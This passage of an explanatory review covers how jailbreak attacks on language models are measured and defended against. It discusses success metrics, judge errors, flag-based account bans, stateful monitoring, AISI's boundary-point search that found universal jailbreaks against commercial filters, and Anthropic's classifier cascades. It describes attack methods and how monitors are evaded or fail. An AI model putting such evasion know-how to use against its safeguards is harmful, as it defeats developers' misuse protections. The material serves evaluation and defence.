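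Researchers also disagree about what to count. TAP uses a second language model to write its prompts and Best-of-N doesn't, so equal numbers of queries can involve very different amounts of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead adds up all the computation, at about two arithmetic operations per model parameter for each token (word fragment) processed. A one-query exchange of 500 tokens then takes about 8 trillion operations with an 8-billion-parameter model and nearly nine times as many with a 70-billion-parameter model.

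He and colleagues object that outsiders can't calculate an attack's computation for closed models, and that two attacks with equal computation may send very different numbers of queries to the target. They use target queries as the main budget and report calls to the attacker's own model separately. This seems better for commercial systems because the developer can see and limit the queries but not the attacker's other computation.

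### Queries to first success

Another way to compare attacks is by queries to first success, the number of attempts an attacker needs before one works. If k of M recorded attempts at a request succeeded, and they could have come in any order, the expected position of the first success is

(M + 1) / (k + 1).

With 100 attempts, this is 50.5 for one success, 20.2 for four and about 2 for fifty.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang et al.) reports the median over only the requests that broke at least once, which can make a strong defence look weak. On Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's main attack broke 93 of 100 requests under one defence and six under another, but the median was 2.8 for both. The median is therefore informative only alongside the attack success rate (ASR).

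He and colleagues average the number of queries over all requests, counting each failure as the full query budget. This average therefore depends on the budget the researchers choose. If half the requests break on the first query and the rest never break, the average is 50.5 queries with a budget of 100 and 500.5 with a budget of 1,000. The effort-weighted score in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* stays close to the ordinary ASR because even the slowest success in the paper's experiments keeps at least 80% of its weight.

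### Stopping attempts and protecting requests

A defence can stop nearly every attempt and still fail at least once on many requests. Zhang and colleagues tested two defences on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. One was a self-check, in which the model assesses the request as part of writing its answer. The other was LlamaGuard-3, a separate input filter.

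| Defence | Attempts that failed | Requests broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 99.8% | 12 of 100 |
| Separate classifier | 95.6% | 10 of 100 |

The percentages correspond to about 23 successful attempts against the self-check and 444 against the classifier, almost twenty times as many. The successful attempts against the self-check covered 12 requests, and those against the classifier covered 10. That difference is too small to show which defence protects more requests.

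The 99.8% includes every attempt that produced no harmful answer, for whatever reason, so it is also not a block rate. The self-check has no separate filter that could block anything. The classifier blocked 92.5% of attempts, and another 3% got past it but produced no harmful answer.

Counts of broken requests are unreliable when successes are this rare. In another run of the self-check experiment, the attack broke 15 requests. When Zhang and colleagues repeated that run with a new random seed on different hardware, it broke 8, although the success rate per attempt only fell from 0.22% to 0.20%.

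ASR@100 also requires the 100 attempts to differ, and in some of the team's early experiments they did not. To check for this, the team counts the distinct replies to each request, takes the median over all requests, and divides it by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means almost every attempt produced a new reply, while 100 identical replies to each request would give 0.01. After the team fixed the problem, the main experiments scored at least 0.97.

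A low score doesn't always indicate a problem, because a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal each time. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a warning to investigate. A high score isn't conclusive either, because a model that samples its words at random can give 100 different replies to one fixed prompt, even though an input filter has judged only that prompt. Counting distinct prompts as well would reveal this.

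### The judge

Errors by an automated judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Suppose a system's true success rate is α, the judge recognises a share t of the real jailbreaks, and it wrongly flags a share f of the other replies. The expected measured rate is

tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge labels 90% of harmful replies and 30% of safe replies as harmful for one system, but 76% and 16% for the other. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough, and they recommend reporting both kinds of error for each system and each attack. They cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive type of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this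 mistake with other models.

Repeated attempts make false alarms more serious. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies. A system that never produced anything harmful could then have a measured ASR@100 of 63%.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 replies that one automated judge had marked as harmful. The replies came from four open models, and people considered only 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful. (The paper in one place gives 22% as the share of harmless replies, but its counts show that it is the harmful share.) Four other judges averaged less than 60% accuracy on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would get 50%.

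These figures overstate how bad judges are in general. The collection contains only replies that one judge had already flagged as successful jailbreaks, so it omits most of the plain refusals that almost any judge would classify correctly. But flagged replies determine a reported success rate.

In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported attack success rate (ASR) of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of judge-flagged replies that were really harmful. That correction suits a search that stops at its first flagged reply, and the researchers recommend collecting several for each request instead. If each flagged reply has a 22% chance of being a real jailbreak, ten have a 92% chance of including at least one, provided the judge's errors are independent. Errors on the same request probably aren't independent, so the real improvement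 would be smaller.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters by scoring the same stored replies twice. GPT-5-mini decided whether each reply carried out the harmful task, and the safety classifier WildGuard labelled replies as harmful or harmless. On Zhang and colleagues' main attack, ASR@100 differed by up to 40 percentage points (54% from GPT-5-mini and 94% from WildGuard). On ordinary Best-of-N, the largest gap was 58 points.

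WildGuard usually gave the higher figure, though in one experiment it gave 12% where GPT-5-mini gave 22%. The gaps were largest with a defence that paraphrases requests. Zhang and colleagues explain that the output restates the request, and WildGuard reacts to the harmful intent in it even if the model hasn't complied.

The judges agreed on 87.6% of 310,000 individual replies, but two judges will often agree by chance when most replies are failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Its median was only 0.41. The team trusted GPT-5-mini because its kappa with one person's labels was 0.68 on a sample of 100 replies, but none of those replies came from the models or the Best-of-N searches in this study.

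Judges can also fail silently. The scoring code the team used counts a failed call to the judge as a safe reply, so if their account ran out of credit halfway through an evaluation, the defence would appear to improve.

### How harmful a reply has to be

People may agree on what a reply contains but disagree on whether it counts as a success. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would never work could count as successes. They also counted partial answers with heavy caveats. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends separating replies that merely aren't refusals from replies that give useful help with something harmful.

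To test a stricter standard, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the successful replies to their main attack into generic filler, partially useful answers, and answers with operationally useful specifics. The table shows how many of 100 requests the attack succeeded on within 100 attempts with the self-check in place. The Gemma figure comes from the run in which the attack succeeded on 15 requests.

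| Model | Any success | Operationally useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15 | 1 |

The stricter standard cut the headline figure to about a third on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. More than half of the Llama-3.1-8B replies counted as successful were filler, such as placeholders or a restatement of the task.

The share of useful answers was about the same with and without the self-check on the three models with enough successes to compare. So in this experiment, the standard for success had a large effect on how dangerous the attack looked but little effect on how helpful the defence looked. The grader examined only replies that already counted as successes, so it could lower the figures but not raise them. Another grader might judge some of those replies differently.

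### Access

An attacker who sees the target's word probabilities usually needs far fewer queries than one who sees only its text, so success rates for the two aren't comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish attacks built by querying the target itself from attacks built on another model and then transferred, and rates for these aren't comparable either. A low rate for a transferred attack may only mean that the two models differ.

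Measured success also depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. Nasr and colleagues assume, as is standard in computer security, that the attacker knows how the system works, and they recommend giving human testers details of every defence in place.

A test can also give the defence information that it wouldn't have in practice. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, the paraphrasing defence included an internal judge, which received the original harmful request instead of the altered version that the attacker sent. A deployed system would see only the altered version. Zhang and colleagues disclose this and don't rely on that defence being strong, but a reader who saw only the success rates wouldn't know that the judge had seen the original request.

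### The study of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

Franco's study is one of the largest recent public tests of leading models, and its results depend on many of these choices. The 7,826 requests cover ten categories of harm and 55 subcategories. An uncensored open model wrote the attack prompts. Franco tried PAIR, the tree search, the single persuasive rewording and six fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play. The five judge models, from different companies, reviewed only the replies that an attack's own scorer had flagged as successes.

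The table shows how the success rate changes with the number of judges who must agree. It pools results from the tree search and the single rewording, the only two attacks run on all three models.

| Judges required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four (the study's rule) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
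| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 did best under every voting rule. Opus 4.8 did better than Fable 5.1 under the stricter rules, but slightly worse when one or two votes were enough. Moving from four judges to five cuts the rate for Opus 4.8 by about three quarters and the rate for Fable 5.1 by half, although Franco writes that it cuts every model's rate by a similar factor. Among the judges, GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of the flagged replies and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%, so a unanimous vote depends mostly on Gemini.

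Judges can agree and still be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous on some requests but consistently disagreed with people. Those judges were older and mostly smaller than Franco's, so his panel may well be better, but he did not check it against human labels on a large scale. In a small sample of unanimous verdicts that he read, about a fifth of the replies opened like a refusal or a warning, and most of these then supplied the harmful content. A judge or auditor who read only the opening would get such cases wrong.

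The panel also couldn't find jailbreaks that an attack's own scorer had missed. Franco used a different scorer for the tree search on Fable 5.1, and the panel confirmed 94% of the replies this scorer flagged, compared with 60% on Fable 5. The higher rate may mean that the new scorer was more cautious and missed more real successes.

The rates for different attacks aren't directly comparable either. Franco reports that on Opus 4.8 the fixed disguises succeeded in 0.17% of individual attempts, with six attempts per request, while the tree search succeeded on 8.5% of requests, with up to 24 queries for each. If the 80 successful disguised attempts were all on different requests, the disguises succeeded on 1.0% of requests. The tree search was clearly stronger, but the difference could be as small as eightfold, compared with fiftyfold between the reported rates.

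The study did not test human attackers, conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns, or searches for a universal jailbreak. PAIR covered only 27 of the 55 subcategories on Fable 5 because of a software fault, and Franco dropped it for Fable 5.1 because of the cost. The tests also lacked production filters and monitoring, which would lower the success rates, while stronger or longer searches would raise them. The results therefore don't show how often a determined attacker would succeed against the deployed products. Franco's conclusion that the models are "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure" goes further than his data, since the attacks failed on most requests and most of the searches were short.

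### Does a robustness figure apply to other searches?

If a defence holds against one search, it may seem reasonable to expect it to hold against others. The case against doing so goes like this:

1. A low success rate shows that a particular search, with its own budget and level of access, seldom found a jailbreak.
2. Other searches will try inputs that this one never tried.
3. A defence that stops the inputs in a test may not stop inputs of a different kind.
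4. Attackers can choose their method after learning about the defence.

It follows that a low rate in one test doesn't show that a different search would also fail.

The first step only describes what the figure measures, and the second is hard to dispute, because even two versions of PAIR can differ a lot in which requests they succeed on. The argument could fail at the third step, because a defence might work for reasons that apply to every attack. The self-check in *Depth, Not Breadth* did not generalise this way. Its designers reported that it stopped an average of 99% of attacks across many methods and models, but an attack outside those tests then got 67 of 100 requests past it on Llama-3.1-8B.

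Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the 12 defences they tested, and success rates that had mostly been near zero rose above 90% in most cases.

Robustness figures are still useful despite this argument. If 100 attempts of one kind fail, an attacker limited to the first ten of them fails too, and a test with many different attacks is better evidence than a test with one. But while one genuine jailbreak proves that a defence can fail, a defence that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against others. Nasr and colleagues therefore say that the most evaluators can do is try hard to break a defence and not succeed.

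One objection is that this standard assumes an unrealistic attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker large computing resources to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They argue that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day doesn't offer the kind of security cryptography does. In response to this style of testing in general, He and colleagues argue that real attackers face query limits and may lose their accounts, so a test with unlimited queries misrepresents their situation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful queries often led to account suspensions.

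The objection is right about queries but weaker about computing power, because attackers can do most of their work on an open model and send a commercial system only a few prompts. Both kinds of test are useful. A test with generous resources shows whether a defence can be broken, while one with a realistic budget shows how well it protects against ordinary attackers.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars a budget-conscious attacker would have to spend to find a reusable universal jailbreak for each model and area of harm. The estimate depends on the price of each query, how often candidate jailbreaks work, and how many tests it takes to confirm that one works reliably. A dollar figure is easier than a percentage to compare with an attacker's likely resources, but both depend on the search method. The leaderboard gives separate estimates for a more efficient and a less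 efficient attacker, both working from a fixed pool of candidates. An attacker with a better method could spend less than either estimate.

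## How searching exposes the searcher

On a system that records flags, most failed attempts leave one, so making more queries increases both the attacker's chance of success and the evidence of the attack. On a service that logged every block, for example, the separate classifier that Zhang and colleagues put in front of Gemma-2-9B would have produced about 9,250 flags from 10,000 attempts.

### Counting the flags

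Let p be the probability that a query succeeds, and f the probability that the filter flags a query that fails. If both stay constant, the first success takes 1/p queries on average, and the failures before it leave an average of

f × (1 − p) / p

flags. With p = 0.1% and f = 90%, that comes to 1,000 queries and about 900 flags.

Now suppose the developer stops an account at its Kth flag. Failures without a flag change nothing, so the outcome depends only on whether a success arrives before K flags do. If a success leaves no flag, the probability that the next event of either kind is a success is

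r = p / [p + f × (1 − p)],

and the attacker succeeds before the Kth flag with probability

1 − (1 − r)^K.

In the example, r is about 0.11%. With a limit of 20 flags, the attacker succeeds before reaching the limit only about 2% of the time. The attacker would have an even chance only if the developer allowed more than 600 flags. The table shows how the result changes with p and f.

| Success per query | Failures flagged | Average flags before first success | Chance of success before 20th flag |
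|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 899 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 18% |
| 1% | 90% | 89 | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 85% |

With the values in the bottom row, making the filter ten times harder to get past helps about as much as making it flag nine times as many failures. So a classifier that flags but never blocks can add real protection, provided the developer acts on its flags.

Unlike ASR@100, the chance of succeeding before a 20-flag limit hardly depends on how evenly p is spread across requests. When every request has p = 0.1%, the chance is 2.2%, compared with 2.0% for a random request when one in ten has p = 1% and the rest have p = 0. The attacker reaches the limit after about 22 queries, too few for the difference between easy and hard requests to matter much.

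An honest user whose harmless queries each have a 0.5% chance of a false flag will collect 20 flags after 4,000 queries on average, or 80 days at 50 queries a day. A lifetime limit of 20 flags would therefore eventually stop nearly every regular user. A limit of 20 flags in any 100 queries would still stop the attacker almost at once, but the honest user would average half a flag per 100 queries and practically never reach it.

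That calculation assumes that false flags are spread evenly across users, which is probably wrong. A security professional might have a fifth of their queries flagged because of their subject, and would then reach 20 flags in about 100 queries. A time window protects heavy users but does little for people whose ordinary work resembles an attack. Developers also have to choose how soon to drop old flags, since dropping them discards evidence.

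*Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on detecting attempts to copy a model's knowledge through mass querying, warns that per-query false-alarm rates can understate the risk to heavy users. At 0.5% per query, an honest session of 50 queries has a 22% chance of at least one false flag. The paper's own detector combines several signals and raised no false alarms on any of the heavy-user profiles tested. The margin was narrow, though, for people asking rapid exam-style questions, whose 95th-percentile suspicion score was 0.57 against a threshold of 0.6.

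### Breadth, depth and pruning

In a Best-of-N search, the number of flags grows in proportion to the number of attempts because each failed attempt is equally likely to be flagged. The defender sees many variants of the same request and a flag rate that stays high, but learns nothing from the order of the queries.

Revising a prompt can reduce the number of flags if it raises the chance of success. In the earlier example, that chance is 1%, 2% and 4% over three rounds. If the filter flags 90% of failures, revising for up to three rounds before starting over takes about 43 queries and produces 38 flags per success, compared with 100 queries and 89 flags for separate attempts at 1%. But each revision builds on the previous prompt, so the flags are easier to connect. If the replies don't help the attacker improve the prompt, revising makes the flags easier to connect without reducing their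 number.

Pruning off-topic prompts, as TAP does, reduces the number of queries by more than it reduces the number of flags. Suppose half of 100 candidate prompts have drifted to harmless topics, and the filter flags 10% of those and 90% of the rest. Sending all 100 produces 50 flags. Sending only the 50 on-topic prompts produces 45, so the share of queries flagged rises from 50% to 90%. A rule based on the flag rate would therefore detect the pruned search sooner. Pruning by score may also make the flags easier to link to each other, since the surviving prompts are often related.

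Real flag rates would vary between attacks, but these calculations suggest that a defender should look at how queries relate to each other as well as how many flags they produce.

### The AI Security Institute's search

The automated technique that UK AISI announced in February 2026 is the clearest public case of a filter being defeated with a large number of queries. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the search's only feedback was whether each input was blocked, yet it found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with 660,000 queries (about $330) and for OpenAI's GPT-5 input filter with 800,000 queries (about $210).

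Each query cost a twentieth of a cent or less, so money was hardly an obstacle, but flags would have been. Even if a filter flagged only one query in 100, 660,000 queries would produce 6,600 flags. The institute used accounts exempt from bans, and it notes that repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban.

The result therefore measures the strength of the filters, not of the whole service with enforcement on. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked argument for how a developer might show that its safeguards are adequate, makes the same distinction. It claims that the safeguards in a test can represent those in deployment, but explicitly excludes account bans. This seems right, because a test that stops whenever the testers lose an account gives little evidence of how the filter would perform against someone who kept going.

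In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the full paper on the search, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that defences that judge each interaction separately are not enough. Because the search triggers so many flags, they recommend adding batch-level monitoring, which looks for attacks in the pattern of many queries. The institute considers banning an account for repeated flags a simple form of this monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI received the results before publication and have developed specific countermeasures.

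### From images to text

Batch-level monitoring comes from defences for image classifiers. The Boundary Attack moves in small steps, so its queries look almost identical. Detecting this similarity requires a "stateful" filter, which evaluates each query using a record of earlier ones, rather than a "stateless" filter, which evaluates each query alone.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that stores each user's recent queries. A neural network converts every image into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to images that look alike. The detector then measures the average distance from a new image to its 50 nearest neighbours in the user's history. If the distance is too small, it reports an attack, and the service can clear the history and cancel the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector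 would flag 0.1% of the images in a standard collection if someone sent them in random order.

The Boundary Attack still succeeded every time, but it took an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. Another attack, NES, took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is the detector's maximum rate because it needs 50 stored images to compare with each new one.

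Chen and colleagues measured the defence by the number of accounts an attacker would lose, assuming that each account costs something to create. By the same measure, the attacker in the worked example, with a limit of 20 flags, would lose about 45 accounts per success. A defence can therefore be useful without making the attack impossible, if it makes each success expensive enough.

The 0.1% false-alarm rate is probably optimistic for real traffic, because the test images were unrelated to each other, whereas an honest customer with a fixed security camera would send thousands of nearly identical pictures. Chen and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defence and could weaken it but not defeat it. However, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later attack broke this family of image defences.

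Sabolić and colleagues also explain why text is harder to monitor. People can reword a request, so a monitor has to compare meanings. Similarity alone is poor evidence of an attack because many honest people ask similar questions. The monitor must also decide whether a group of similar queries is harmful.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls it a strong indicator of iterative jailbreaking when a user sends near-duplicates of requests that the system has already refused. But honest users also rephrase a question when a filter wrongly blocks it. A filter that wrongly blocks more requests will therefore make more honest users look like attackers, at least for a few queries.

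### Tests on language models

Most tests of stateful monitoring for language models have used a related attack, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into questions that each seem harmless. The results apply only partly to jailbreak searches, because a search usually repeats one request instead of splitting it.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a monitor that tracks each user. It keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts and gives them to a language model, which labels the user as harmful or harmless. They reported the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Using the user's history instead of single prompts raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge. With a smaller filter trained for the task, the AUC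 rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the history evidently helps more when the model reading it can interpret it.

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed that the defender has no reliable information about who sent a query. Their system learns to represent fragments of the same harmful goal similarly, even when they share few words, and uses a second, fixed comparison to avoid flagging people who merely discuss related topics. It detected more than 76% of harmful goals that were absent from its training data, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. Language models wrote the fragments, however, and real attackers may divide their tasks differently.

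Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, looked for hacking campaigns split across many accounts. Their monitor scores each conversation, groups it with similar ones from other users, and sends a group to a language model for review when enough suspicion has built up. The table compares this monitor with one that sees a single conversation at a time. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests.

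| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The improvement is moderate, and there are many false alarms. Refusing 1.5% of 27,200 harmless conversations means about 400 wrong refusals, which is more than the 272 harmful conversations mixed in with them. A public service probably has a far higher proportion of harmless traffic, and the researchers report that the advantage over ordinary monitoring narrows as harmless traffic grows.

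The researchers' monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which they had not designed it to do. Six testers with full access to its workings attacked it in 2,985 sessions over two months. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, because people looking for jailbreaks reuse variants of the same attack. Within a single conversation, extra activity stopped improving detection fairly early.

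In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues ran the first test aimed directly at iterative jailbreak searches. Three of them had also worked on the AISI search. They adapted the clustering monitor from the hacking study so that once a group of similar queries reaches a set size, a second language model reads a sample of them together. If it judges the group harmful, the system blocks every later query that falls into it. On 35 HarmBench requests, the AISI search succeeded on 77% against a filter that judged each query separately and on none against the stateful version. PAIR's success rate fell from 80% to 9%. Once the monitor blocks a group, the search receives only blocks and loses the feedback it depends on.

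The stateful filter blocked 3.5% of real users' harmless queries, ten times the single-query filter's 0.35%. On a service with ten million harmless queries a day, that would be 350,000 wrong blocks instead of 35,000. These errors would also affect some users more than others, since a person whose questions resemble a blocked group may be refused repeatedly. The researchers built both filters from general-purpose models with written instructions, so a purpose-built system might do better.

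The title of their paper refers to the further finding that attacks adapted to this kind of monitor still succeeded on up to 100% of the requests. The drop to zero therefore applies only to searches not adapted to the monitor.

Keeping a record doesn't help if the individual scores are uninformative. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that adds up harm scores over the turns of a conversation and raises an alarm when the total climbs. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor missed 2,220 of these. It raised an alarm in 12% of the jailbroken conversations and 15% of the others. Some alarms in the second group may have been correct, because a failed attack is still an attack, but the monitor didn't single out the successful ones. According to the paper, each message in a role-play attack looks polite, and the harm lies in the framing that the messages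 build up together. When each message scores close to zero, the total stays close to zero too.

The timing of detection matters as much as the rate. If a monitor flags the 900th query, the developer can ban the attacker, but the attacker keeps any answer received on the 800th. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which discusses attempts to copy commercial models, concludes from public reports that existing batch-level defences probably detect attacks only after the fact. The research monitors are meant to work in real time, and Brown and Bhargav's team measured little extra delay for about 99% of simulated traffic. Late detection still has some value, because a developer can study the recorded queries and repair the filter before someone reuses a universal jailbreak.

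### Accounts and enforcement

Developers already act on accumulated flags. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may revoke access to its most capable cyber models for seven days when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. Customers can contact support if they want access back sooner.

Many of these customers are businesses whose own users send the queries. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes giving each user a separate identifier as a stable way to trace activity to one end user. If a business does this, OpenAI can cut off one user after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may cut off the whole organisation. In biology and chemistry, a high-confidence violation can lead OpenAI to block an identifier from all future GPT-5 requests, and the company currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier, according to its *Safety checks*.

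OpenAI acknowledges that it sometimes flags legitimate security work. *Cyber Safety*, which OpenAI wrote for its GPT-5.3-Codex coding model, described a plan to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. Request-level checks would be fairer to a specialist with many innocent flags, but they give up some of the evidence that only an account's history can provide. Extra checks can still depend on recent account activity, according to an OpenAI help page about GPT-5.6, and some users see a message that their conversations have "multiple flags".

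Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations among the reasons for a ban. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, as reported in the January edition. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't show how many people were looking for jailbreaks.

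### False accusations

If attackers are rare, even an accurate detection rule can stop more honest accounts than attackers. Suppose one account in 10,000 is running a search, and a rule catches 90% of those accounts while wrongly stopping 0.1% of honest ones. About 11 of every 12 accounts it stops will be honest.

Appeals reveal only some of these mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans. Those reversals were 4% of appeals but 0.14% of bans. The campaign No AI Lockout quotes similar proportions from Anthropic's figures for late 2025, with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The true error rate could be well above 0.14%, because many wrongly banned people may never appeal and Anthropic decides the appeals itself. It could also be well below 4%, because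 people who believe they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal.

The right threshold depends on what happens when an account crosses it. An extra check that delays a reply does little harm to an honest user, so a developer can reasonably apply it after a few flags. A permanent ban can make someone lose their work, so it should require much stronger evidence, preferably with a person reviewing the queries. Temporarily stricter filtering lies between the two and seems the better default for accounts with many flags and no clear sign of intent, because it makes further searching harder without treating the user as guilty.

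Flags can't show why someone sent a query, because safety researchers, hobbyists and criminals can all leave the same record. Enforcement can also discourage independent checks of the filters, as it did in the case of *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Approved-access programmes help only people who know about them and whom the company accepts.

### Privacy and the limits of an account

Stateful monitoring requires the developer to keep information about what people ask. Chen and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that storing queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. Converting queries into lists of numbers saves space and avoids keeping full copies, but the numbers must still preserve enough meaning for the monitor to compare queries. Sun and colleagues' system doesn't need user identities, but it still needs a searchable record of everyone's earlier requests.

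*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists a user's past interactions, other users' interactions and background information about the user as possible evidence of misuse. It notes that a developer may want to use only some of these because of privacy, cost and the inconvenience of identity checks. *Magnet* (2026) goes further toward surveillance, arguing for tracking what each user has had the system produce over many sessions, because a harmful goal may not be apparent in any single session. A longer record also gives the developer more information about people who have done nothing wrong.

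OpenAI has agreed not to retain data from some of its business customers. For these customers, it applies additional checks to individual requests, along with its usual limits on suspicious activity. This is a sensible compromise, but checking individual requests can't replace having the content of a long history.

An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. Several people may share one, and a business account may carry queries from thousands. The per-user monitor that Brown and Sabbaghi's team tested depends on the provider being able to trace all of a user's queries to that user, even across sessions. If the provider can't, 20 flags may be false alarms from many honest people, or only a small part of one person's search. Grouping queries by content avoids relying on the account, but the system may then block someone for what strangers have asked.

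## Can a filter be made to withstand every search?

Monitoring makes a search riskier for the person running it. A developer can also try to build a filter that is harder to get past. The best-documented attempt is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which have two published versions. The filters around Fable 5 extend that work.

### Training a filter from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what the filter should block and what it should allow. In Anthropic's example for chemical weapons, the permitted topics include high-school chemistry, and the forbidden ones include purifying restricted chemicals. The company turns such rules into training data in four steps:

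1. A language model with no training to refuse writes requests on every topic in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Automated tools vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that has descriptions of known attack techniques writes new attacks.
4. Anthropic adds harmless requests from contractors, so that the filter doesn't learn to block too much.

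Anthropic then uses these examples to train language models as classifiers. If another danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new data.

The system has both an input filter and an output filter. The output filter reads the reply while the model is still writing it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the finished reply will be harmful. If sₜ is the estimate after t tokens and T is the length of the reply, the system cuts the reply off whenever

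max(s₁, s₂, …, s_T) > c,

where c is a threshold that the developer chooses. A single false spike is therefore enough to interrupt a harmless answer, and the user keeps whatever text appeared before the cut. In one test, a software error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. The classification was right and the filter still leaked.

### The 2025 tests

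In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody got it to answer all ten, even when answers needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

Anthropic then built a more practical version, which cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These results are good, but Anthropic tested this version with synthetic prompts, whereas people had attacked the prototype. Neither test therefore showed that a single system was both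 practical and resistant to determined human attackers.

The public challenge of February 2025 came closer. In one week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in more than 300,000 chats trying to get past eight questions. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It called a second participant's jailbreak borderline because the participant had to supply parts of an answer and adapt the jailbreak to several questions.

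Testers had found no universal jailbreak in the earlier test, despite spending more hours on it, but that doesn't mean the prototype was stronger. If testers find one per 3,700 hours on average, they have a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout the challenge, whereas it could update a live system as soon as it noticed an attack.

### The 2026 version

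A classifier that checks only the prompt or only the reply can miss harm that is clear when the two are read together. In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor built around an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply in the context of the prompt. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so the rest of the work focused on reducing the compute it needed.

The solution was a cascade. A cheap first stage checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the model's own internal activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe costs almost nothing. In one worked example, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. For the exchanges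 it passes on, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The table compares the four systems that Anthropic tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Cost of filters (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
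|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the old system added about 25% to the cost of running the model, as in 2025, the final one adds less than 1%.

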